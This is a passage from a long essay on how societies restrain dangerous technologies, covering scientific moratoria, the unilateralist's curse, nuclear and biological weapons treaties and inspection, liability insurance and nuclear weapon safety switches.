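Scientists have also tried to restrain one another. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop this research until they could discuss the dangers (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). The moratorium held until February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

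Any well-equipped molecular biology laboratory could have broken the pause, but it would have gained a lead of a few months and risked losing the respect of the colleagues who reviewed its papers and grant applications. The biotechnology industry was too small to offer a larger reward. The pause was also short and had a clear end. Asilomar shows that scientists can stop when they give up little by stopping. The feared outbreaks never came, even after regulators relaxed the rules, so the pause is not evidence that scientists prevented a disaster.

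The norm against editing the genes of future children has already failed once. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to try this until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. In November 2018, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. Many scientists condemned him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison.

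Many fertility clinics and laboratories could have done what He Jiankui did, because the editing tools were cheap and widely available. The consequences for him were severe, but they came after the births. He seems to have expected fame, which required revealing what he had done, so the prospect of being found out did not deter him. Several foreign scientists knew something of his plans but did not raise a public alarm. The norm had also become less clear in 2017, when a committee of the American National Academies wrote that such trials might one day be permissible under strict conditions. The case was not a catastrophe for anyone beyond the families involved, but a norm that stops all but one researcher would not be good enough if the work involved a dangerous pathogen.

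Mirror bacteria could spread dangerously through people, animals and plants. Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so immune systems might fail to recognise it and predators might be unable to digest it. On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to efforts to create one and published a 299-page technical report, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. Some of them had worked towards mirror life themselves, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, and they did not believe anyone was still trying to make mirror bacteria.

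Support for restraint on mirror life has grown quickly. *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (ECOticias, 2026) reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they will not fund such work, and that the World Health Organization explained the danger in February 2026. But these are recommendations and individual refusals. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct as a step towards government action, and in July 2026 *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) was still urging governments to begin building collective restraint.

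Scientists also disagree about which research to restrict. Mirror versions of single proteins could make useful drugs because they last longer in the body, but they are also steps towards a living mirror cell. *Mirror Life* (2025) describes two articles in *Nature* that September on whether and how to restrict this precursor work. A ban on the finished organism would hinder medicine very little. Extending the ban to its components would hinder medicine more, so more people would have a reason to break it.

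Very few groups could currently defect by building a mirror organism. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* cited scientists who thought the technology was more than ten years away and very expensive. That protection is temporary, and in March 2026 the UN's scientific advisers judged that laboratories were getting closer to being able to build a mirror organism, BBC Science Focus reported.

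Anyone who believes the warnings has little reason to make a mirror bacterium, because it could kill them too. Kalra and colleagues think the people most likely to defect are those who reject the warnings, believe they can contain the organism, or imagine they could control it as a weapon. The first two groups might mean no harm.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and colleagues study what happens when several well-meaning actors can each take a step that affects everyone. Suppose that the step is in fact harmful, and that each actor wrongly judges it safe with chance p, independently of the others. One actor holds back with chance 1 − p, and all n hold back with chance (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

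1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This formula applies when every actor has to hold back for restraint to work. If ten actors are each wrong 5% of the time, independently of one another, at least one will take the harmful step about 40% of the time.

| Number of actors | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 92.3% |

Bostrom and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". In their model, each actor estimates the value of the step with a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single actor goes ahead 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action, but the most optimistic estimate determines what happens, and that estimate tends to rise as the group grows.

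One historical example is the secret of the hydrogen bomb. By the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had chosen not to reveal it. Staff at an American magazine, the *Progressive*, thought that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of an important debate, so they worked out the mechanism and published it.

The curse is weaker if the actors tend to make the same mistakes. Ten laboratories that always reached the same verdict would be wrong 5% of the time, the same as a single laboratory.

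### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation become less willing to act alone. They describe three ways to follow it. The first is to share evidence and talk, which may settle the disagreement. This does not work if the information is dangerous or the actors do not know who the others are.

The second is for each actor to correct for the curse privately. A sensible bidder at an auction offers less than their estimate, because the winner is usually the person who overestimated most. Similarly, a scientist can ask how good an idea would look if everyone else able to try it had decided against it. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead whenever the estimate is above zero, but each of four actors should go ahead only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. Bostrom and colleagues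 admit that few people could make this calculation in a real case.

The third is to "comply in action, defy in thought", which means leaving the decision to the group while remaining free to disagree with it. The group might follow existing laws and customs, or take a vote. Even an arbitrary rule would help. If only the tallest of the ten actors could decide, the chance of a mistake would fall from 40% to 5%. If at least six of the ten had to agree, it would fall to about three in a million, provided their errors were independent. Shared misconceptions would make the chance much higher.

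Deciding who should vote is difficult. If only those able to act can vote, the result may favour action, because people who thought the project foolish never acquired the skills for it. A vote among laboratories that could build a mirror cell would have this bias. Bostrom and colleagues mention including everyone the decision would affect, but do not settle the question.

One objection to conformity is that it would have stopped some admirable people. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access would probably have voted against it. They answer that history may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones, and that a wider vote might have supported him. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that fear of punishment and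 loyalty to friends already make people too reluctant to act alone, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress everywhere. It counts Petrov among the helpful unilateralists, but he is a weak example because judging the warning was his job and other command centres would have checked it.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks society often deals with the problem already. For example, a chemist can safely propose a doubtful new drug because later trials exist to catch its side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where no such check exists.

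A society can tolerate many people who ignore the majority when their mistakes, such as a mistaken book or a bad product, leave time for correction. It seems right not to extend that tolerance to the release of a mirror bacterium, which might leave no time. Too much caution also does harm, but a delayed experiment can usually go ahead later.

### When a norm can carry weight

Even a norm of deferring to the group has to give each actor a reason to comply. Suppose that breaking a norm would bring an actor a gain g. The breach would cost them s in self-respect, and there is a chance q that others would find out and impose a loss L, by shunning them or by abandoning their own restraint. An actor who weighs these things will keep to the norm if

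g < s + q × L

If the gain from breaking the norm is worth 10, the loss from being discovered is 40 and the actor feels no shame, the norm holds only when the chance of discovery is above 25%. If shame is worth 6, the chance only has to be above 10%. Formal penalties can add to the loss, but a fine can also reduce shame if people come to see it as a price.

Nuclear weapons meet these conditions unusually well. Only nine states have them, nobody could hide their use for long, and in most wars they have offered little military advantage. The survey results suggest that the last condition matters a great deal, because support for a nuclear strike rose when it offered a larger advantage. But a state can break the ban on biological weapons in secret, and an AI developer that abandons a voluntary pledge may gain a whole market.

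Mirror bacteria meet two of the conditions for now, since few laboratories could make them and the benefits are small. But violations would be hard to discover in time. Kalra and colleagues find few reliable early warning signs, and by the first successful experiment it might already be too late to contain the bacteria. They therefore recommend monitoring and verification, along with early agreement on the norm while few laboratories are capable of the work.

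## Institutions: rules, inspection and enforcement

Monitoring a ban on mirror bacteria would fall to an institution, which can send inspectors and impose penalties, while colleagues can only disapprove. An institution sets a rule, observes what people do, judges whether they have complied, imposes a consequence if they have not, and revises the rule when it proves inadequate. A violator can escape punishment if observation, judgement or enforcement fails.

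The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), opened for signature in 1972, handle these steps very differently.

| Step | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Set a rule | Only five states may have them | No state may have them |
| Observe conduct | International inspectors check accounts and sites | States send one another yearly reports |
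| Judge compliance | The inspectors' agency and its 35-member board | No standing body |
| Impose a consequence | UN Security Council | UN Security Council |
| Revise the rule | Conference about every five years; the agency can also propose new checks | Conference about every five years |

### How inspectors count nuclear material

The NPT lets the five states that tested a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. Every other member promises not to acquire any and to accept "safeguards", which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The terms of these checks follow a model agreement, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972).

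The core of safeguards is material accounting, which resembles a shop's stocktaking. A plant's operator records how much plutonium or uranium the plant held at the start of a period, how much arrived and how much left, and then measures what is there at the end. The difference is the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If it finds only 108 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. The state reports these figures to the IAEA, whose inspectors compare them with the operator's records, count and weigh containers, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory.

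Imperfect instruments and material stuck in pipes can create a gap between the recorded and measured amounts even when nobody has stolen anything. Theft can also go undetected because the books still balance, as when the worker at Podolsk kept his thefts within the expected losses. Detection is harder at large plants, since a plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg.

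The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", which its glossary defines as approximately the amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). The uncertainty of 80 kg would therefore cover ten significant quantities. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* explains that the figures allow for losses during manufacture and are not the smallest amounts that can sustain an explosion. Critics have long argued that the thresholds are too high, because the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

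Inspectors also have to notice a diversion early enough for governments to respond. The IAEA therefore tries to match its detection time to the time a state would need to turn diverted material into bomb components. The agency assumes that the state has already built the necessary facilities, tested the processes and made the other parts of the bomb, according to glossary text in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The usual goals are to detect a diversion within one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for natural and low-enriched uranium.

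The one-month goal looks too slow by the IAEA's own estimates, under which converting plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into weapon components takes only seven to ten days. A well-prepared state could finish before the next monthly check.

Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. A broken or replaced seal shows that someone has opened a container, although the seal cannot prevent it. Cameras take pictures at set intervals and have housings that show signs of tampering. If the seals and cameras leave no gaps in the record, inspectors do not have to measure everything again at each visit.

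### What the accounts missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. In the 1980s, inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly learning to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. It built calutrons, large machines that separate isotopes electromagnetically, a method the United States had used in the Second World War. The inspectors' records showed no discrepancy because Iraq had never declared the secret work.

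After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. That June, a team photographed lorries carrying calutrons away from a site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Inspectors later learned that, after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had also begun a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel. Material accounting could have detected that diversion, but perhaps too late, because visits were six months apart.

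The IAEA acknowledged that it had concentrated on material and activities that states declared. It could correct part of this problem under existing agreements but needed new legal powers for the rest. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol to provide them. A state that accepts the protocol must report much more, including its uranium mines, its manufacture of centrifuge parts and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit undeclared locations at 24 hours' notice, or two hours when they are already at the site, and wipe surfaces for dust that may reveal enrichment.

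Revising the nuclear inspection rules took six years, and the resulting Additional Protocol is voluntary. About 140 states have brought it into force. Iran signed it in 2003 and applied it for some years, but never ratified it and stopped applying it in 2021. Even with full access, inspectors cannot take swipe samples from every building in a country, so they still rely on satellite images, trade records and tips from governments to decide where to look.

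The IAEA's yearly conclusions reflect such limits. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reported that the agency concluded only that items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, had remained in peaceful use. All three countries have nuclear weapons, which is compatible with that conclusion.

### North Korea and the missing penalty

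In North Korea, observation and judgement worked reasonably well. It declared in 1992 that it had separated only a small amount of plutonium, in a single operation. The IAEA found traces from several operations in its samples, so it asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT. The treaty allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

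North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 the United States negotiated the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal broke down in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. That December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty again in January 2003.

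The IAEA reported the matter to the Security Council the following month, but the council's permanent members did not agree on a response. The council did not impose broad sanctions until five days after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. The sanctions have not made North Korea give up its weapons.

The IAEA cannot punish violations, so it reports its findings to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a penalty. Those members also have to consider the risk of war and their other interests. The NPT's withdrawal clause makes enforcement harder, because a state can build up its nuclear industry as a member and then leave. Several governments have proposed that a departing state should remain responsible for earlier violations and return equipment it acquired as a member, but the treaty has not changed.

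Even so, the inspections were useful. The discrepancy gave governments a decade's warning, and the freeze kept North Korea from producing plutonium at its main site for about eight years.

### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The BWC bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Members can consult one another about a suspicion or ask the Security Council to investigate. When the treaty opened for signature, the United States had already given up its own biological weapons, and many officials thought the weapons had little military value, so it seemed acceptable to leave out verification in order to get a ban quickly.

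The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments that kept its official documents. The following year it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially produced vaccines and other civilian goods but also developed biological weapons. By the 1980s, the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people in military and civilian institutes. They prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons and tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. The convention did not provide for inspections, so neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could reassure the other. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's second-in-command, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed that the United States had given up its own biological weapons.

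In April 1979, an anthrax outbreak began in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, killing at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and sent officials to seize meat from traders. When the United States asked for an explanation in 1980, Soviet officials gave the same one, and several American scientists found it plausible. The American government could have complained to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

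The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues settled the question after the Soviet Union collapsed. They interviewed victims' families and mapped where each victim had been during the day. They reported in *Science* in 1994 that most had been in a narrow strip running south-east from a military laboratory, and that weather records showed the wind had blown along this strip on 2 April. Contaminated meat would not have produced this pattern. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the outbreak.

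Western governments learned how large the programme was from a defector rather than an institution. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, went to Britain in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. American and British experts then visited some of the civilian sites, but the visits soon broke down, and Russia has never opened its main military laboratories to them.

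### A treaty with four staff

After their experience with Iraq and the Soviet Union, BWC members spent more than six years negotiating a verification protocol. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare certain laboratories and production plants, and created an organisation to visit them and investigate suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft that July. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would put companies' trade secrets and biodefence research at risk. The negotiations collapsed that year.

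In 2006, members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) created an Implementation Support Unit, which organises meetings and collects reports but has no power to inspect. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025), a 2022 conference decided to increase the unit's staff from three to four. By comparison, the IAEA employs about 2,500 people, although many of them do not work on safeguards.

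The yearly reports cover matters such as defence research, unusual outbreaks and vaccine plants. As of September 2025, the unit had never received reports from more than 113 of the 189 members (about 60%) in one year. Nobody is responsible for checking whether the reports are true.

Russia is the only state that has ever asked the Security Council to investigate an alleged violation of the BWC. In 2022 it accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The episode also shows that when accusations are left to politicians and there is no trusted investigator, a government can make a baseless claim that no neutral body has the authority to refute.

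### Can anyone verify a ban on biological weapons?

Many governments and scientists doubt that inspectors could ever check biological material as they check fissile material. Unlike plutonium, bacteria multiply, and one that divides every half hour could in theory have about 280 trillion descendants in a day if it had enough food. An "amount unaccounted for" therefore means little, and a state could destroy its stock before an inspection and grow a new one from a single vial.

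Equipment does not reliably show inspectors whether a state is making biological weapons, because the same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon. Many dangerous bacteria also occur in nature, so finding them does not prove that a weapons programme exists. The difference between defence and attack may depend on what scientists intend to do with their results, which no instrument can measure. If inspectors cleared a state that was cheating, other governments might wrongly relax, as some did after routine inspections in Iraq.

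These arguments rule out copying material accounting, but inspectors can check other things. To turn bacteria into weapons, Soviet scientists also needed large production lines, machines for drying and milling, places to fill munitions and open-air test ranges. In the 1990s, UN inspectors in Iraq noticed that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the food for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use, and they could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents in bulk, but it did not admit filling weapons with them until August, after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected. But those inspectors worked under powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country, and few states would accept such inspections voluntarily.

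The Chemical Weapons Convention is another precedent. It has had its own inspectorate since 1997, even though chemical factories also make both harmless and dangerous products. Inspectors confirmed in 2023 that the last declared stockpiles had been destroyed. They did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined, although investigators later identified its air force as responsible for several attacks. Chemistry is still an easier case because chemicals, like plutonium, do not reproduce.

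Defenders of verification also argue that it need not be certain to detect a violation. If each visit to a secret weapons plant had a 10% chance of revealing something, ten independent visits would have a 65% chance of doing so, which might deter a government that greatly feared exposure. The chance would be lower if the plant used the same cover story and cleaning routine for every visit, because the visits would then tend to fail together. Investigations after an outbreak are less prone to this weakness. At Sverdlovsk, the government could confiscate hospital records but could not change where people had been or how the wind had blown.

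The objection is strongest against promises to detect a small secret laboratory and weakest for a military programme as large as the Soviet Union's Biopreparat, which inspectors might have had a fair chance of noticing. They would have much less chance of finding a few people working with one freezer, a problem more like policing DNA sellers than verifying a treaty.

### Where the two regimes stand in late 2026

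The NPT's members could not agree on any revision in 2026. The president of the four-week conference in New York, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced on 22 May that he would not put the final draft to a decision because there was no consensus. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence forbidding Iran ever to seek nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities.

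Negotiators had already weakened the text in the hope of agreement. They removed a mention of Iran's "non-compliance", an expression of concern about North Korea's programme, and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate new limits, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The conferences of 2015 and 2022 had failed too. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each of the three deadlocked over a single regional issue and argues that the conferences should not focus on such issues. Members can no longer agree even on a joint description of the problems, though the failures do not cancel anyone's duties under the treaty or stop inspections.

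The limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals have also ended. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed the United States and Russia no more than 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, but verification had broken down years earlier. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) adds that Russia also stopped exchanging the required data, although both sides said they were keeping to the limits.

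President Vladimir Putin offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Russia and the United States still had no dialogue on the subject six months after the expiry. In October Trump said he was willing to discuss disarmament with Putin and Xi at a possible meeting in November, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026). The American position has some logic, since a treaty between two countries cannot limit China's growing arsenal, but for now none of the three has a binding limit.

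Inspectors in Iran visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026, but they have been unable to visit the most important sites since Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. They do not know what has happened to 440.9 kg of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60% before the attacks. That uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. A new war began on 28 February 2026. On 15 November, Iran's deputy foreign minister ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ends for good and Iran's conditions are met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). He suspected the IAEA's request was meant to show how well American weapons had worked.

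That suspicion may be only an excuse, but it reflects a real weakness of inspection, which depends on a state believing that openness will not help its enemies attack it. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the attacks began that day. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is.

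The IAEA says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some declared material. Libnanews notes that this is not evidence of diversion. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, for the first time in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The board could find Iran non-compliant without seeing the sites, because refusing to cooperate is itself a breach. As with North Korea, any penalty now depends on the council.

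The BWC is closer to revision than at any time since 2001. In 2022 its members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with verification back on the agenda. By the end of August 2026 they had agreed most of the wording of the group's report, but had only five negotiating days left, at the final session on 7–11 December (UNODA, *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*). NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies limits on transfers of materials and technology as a major dispute. Some states want easier access for peaceful purposes, and others want to keep the right to refuse exports that might help a weapons programme.

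Even if the BWC talks succeed, the convention would still be far from having inspectors. In August, delegates were settling verification passages about what future discussions might cover, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The draft would also set up two standing mechanisms, one to review developments in science and the other to help countries cooperate on peaceful biology. An Italian ambassador warned the group that the whole process might "implode" without agreement.

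The group decides by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. Russia has already used this power at the BWC's annual meetings, where its objections to the rules on observers prevented proper discussion of the budget and the support unit after 2022 (CBW Events, 2025). In December 2025 the annual meeting again failed to adopt its programme of work (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025). The United States promoted a proposal at that meeting to use AI for verification, but CBW Events wrote that many aspects remained unresolved.

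### Liability and insurance

Some institutions can work without their own inspectors. A law can make companies pay for the harm they cause, leaving victims to sue and insurers to check how careful their customers are. The Price-Anderson Act has done this for American nuclear power since 1957. At the time, insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and manufacturers were unwilling to build power plants if one accident could ruin them.

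The act now works in two stages. Each reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, every company with a large power reactor must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. The total is about $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about any damage beyond this, and the companies owe nothing more. In return, they give up some legal defences after a serious accident, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

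The second stage gives each company a financial interest in the safety of its competitors. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams visit and rate plants. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to the institute. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

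Liability gives companies less reason to prevent an accident when the damage would be greater than they can pay. Let p be the yearly chance of an accident, D the damage and L the most the responsible companies will pay. The expected yearly harm is p × D, but if D is larger than L, the companies' expected yearly bill is only p × L. Economists call this the judgement-proof problem.

Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $200 billion of damage. The expected harm is $20 million a year, but if liability is capped at $16 billion, the expected liability is $1.6 million. Halving the risk would be worth $10 million a year to society but only $0.8 million to those who would pay, so liability alone would give them no reason to spend $2 million a year on it. The operator would have even less reason, because other companies would pay most of the $16 billion.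 But the operator would also lose a valuable reactor and perhaps its whole business, so this calculation understates its reasons for care.

Abolishing the cap would not solve the problem. Japanese law set no limit on the Fukushima operator's liability for the 2011 accident. The costs came to more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion, and the company survived only because the government took control of it and financed the compensation. Compulsory insurance raises L, but insurers also have limited capital and cannot easily price insurance against an accident that has never happened. If an engineered pandemic killed millions, no company or insurer could pay a meaningful share of the damages, and victims might never find out which laboratory to sue.

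Liability is most useful against accidents that are frequent enough for insurers to learn from and small enough for a company to pay for. For the largest accidents, a regulator has to require precautions in advance.

### What the comparison can show

Inspection may explain only part of why the nuclear regime succeeded and the biological regime, which had no inspectors, failed. The Soviet programme shows that a rule may not restrain anyone who wants to break it if nobody checks compliance. But plutonium is also far easier to count than bacteria, so the technology may explain much of the difference. It may also explain why only the nuclear regime had inspectors, since governments are more willing to pay for inspection where they expect it to work.

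The results are also more mixed than this account suggests. Nine states have nuclear weapons despite inspections. Hardly any state is known to have a biological arsenal today, though this is partly because no inspectors are looking for one. Governments may also have had little wish to build biological weapons, which are hard to control on a battlefield and which many people find repugnant. With only two regimes to compare, nobody can separate the effect of inspection from these other influences.

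Iraq is a better comparison, because the country and the government stayed the same while the inspectors' powers changed. In the 1980s, Iraq hid a nuclear programme from inspectors who could see only declared sites. It also hid a biological weapons programme, which was covered by a treaty that provided for no inspectors. After 1991, inspectors who could go anywhere and demand import records uncovered both programmes within about four years. These wider powers seem to have mattered for biological as well as nuclear weapons, but Iraq accepted them only because it had lost a war.

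## Technology: locks, screening and detection

The inspectors who uncovered Iraq's programmes needed instruments as well as legal powers. A technical safeguard blocks a dangerous action, detects it, helps someone prove that they are keeping a rule, or limits the damage afterwards. A lock can stop even people who are not deterred by shame or penalties. But its designers have to foresee how it might fail, and its users can leave it open.

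### Locking a nuclear weapon

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never work otherwise. This premise underlies the safety switches that Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, first designed in the 1960s (Sandia Lab News, 2013). The two demands conflict because every extra lock is another part that could fail in a war. A 1959 Sandia study described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

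A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the correct codes. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, it needs two codes, entered at nearly the same time, so that nobody can arm the weapon alone. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, starting with weapons in Europe, where allied forces would have delivered some of them. A soldier or terrorist who seized a locked weapon could not simply set it off, but the lock does not stop people who have the codes.

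Another kind of safeguard protects against accidents. A fire or crash might send an electric current to the firing circuit by a route that bypasses the code lock, so engineers also had to control where electricity could go.

### What failed at Goldsboro

The Goldsboro accident of January 1961 defeated three of the four safety mechanisms in a bomb designed before modern safety switches. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a 1987 Sandia review that describes what happened inside the bomb. A pin kept the bomb's generator switched off. The pin had to move horizontally to come out, but it was attached to a cord so that the crew could pull it from the cockpit. As the B-52 broke up, its bomb bay twisted and pulled the pin out.

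The remaining steps followed much as they would have in an attack. The generator supplied power as the bomb fell away, pressure switches responded to the drop, the parachute opened and a timer ran. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire. One switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe", so the bomb did not explode. A full explosion would have yielded about four megatons.

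Most of these steps confirmed the same fact, that the bomb had left an aircraft and was falling. That would also be true in a crash, so they offered little protection against one. The last switch depended instead on a decision by the crew, but it was a poor device to rely on. In a film Sandia made for its own staff, engineers mention more than 30 incidents in which a switch of this type had operated by accident. They do not say how often such switches stayed in place, so this is not a failure rate.

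The second bomb fell without a parachute. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also damaged the electrical contacts, and the National Security Archive judges that it was not close to a nuclear detonation. Official accounts differ on whether its conventional explosives went off. The archive also notes that a programme to remove the cords from bombs of this family was already under way when the aircraft crashed.

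### Strong links and weak links

According to *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011), designers before Goldsboro had relied on untested assumptions, such as that soldered joints would come apart in an accident or that a short circuit would turn the bomb into a dud. Later tests showed that wiring and circuit boards behave unpredictably in accidents, and that some short circuits make matters worse. In December 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire, and parts of the weapons burned. Designers concluded that they should expect fire, crushing, shock and stray current in the same accident, and in the worst possible order.

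The two main elements of the modern design are strong links and weak links. A strong link is a tough switch that keeps electrical energy away from the parts needed for a nuclear explosion. It lets energy through only when it receives a signal that shows a person intends to use the weapon, and that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to explode and that fails permanently under conditions such as great heat.

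The weapon's safety depends on the weak link always failing before the strong link. A long enough fire might eventually destroy the strong link, but by then it should have destroyed the weak link, leaving the weapon unable to explode as designed. Engineers ensure this order by relying on physical properties such as a material's melting point, so they do not have to predict every possible accident.

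American requirements limit the chance of a premature nuclear explosion to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and to one in a million per accident. The historical record cannot confirm these figures. Donnell counts 32 accidents that burned or detonated a weapon's explosives or spread radioactive material, none of which caused even a partial nuclear explosion. But even if each accident had carried a 2% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would have been about a 50% chance that none occurred. Many of the accidents also involved older designs. Donnell accepts that no number of destructive tests could confirm the figures either, so confidence in the weapons rests on physics and on the quality of their manufacture.

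A better design also does not make weapons built without it any safer. In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts could not show how unsafe some of the existing weapons were. Because no accidental detonation had ever occurred, officials reasoned that they could do more studies and improve the stockpile gradually. The experts found this disturbing and named four types of weapon that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, but the same four types remained a concern in the 1987 review.

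### A launch code of eight zeros

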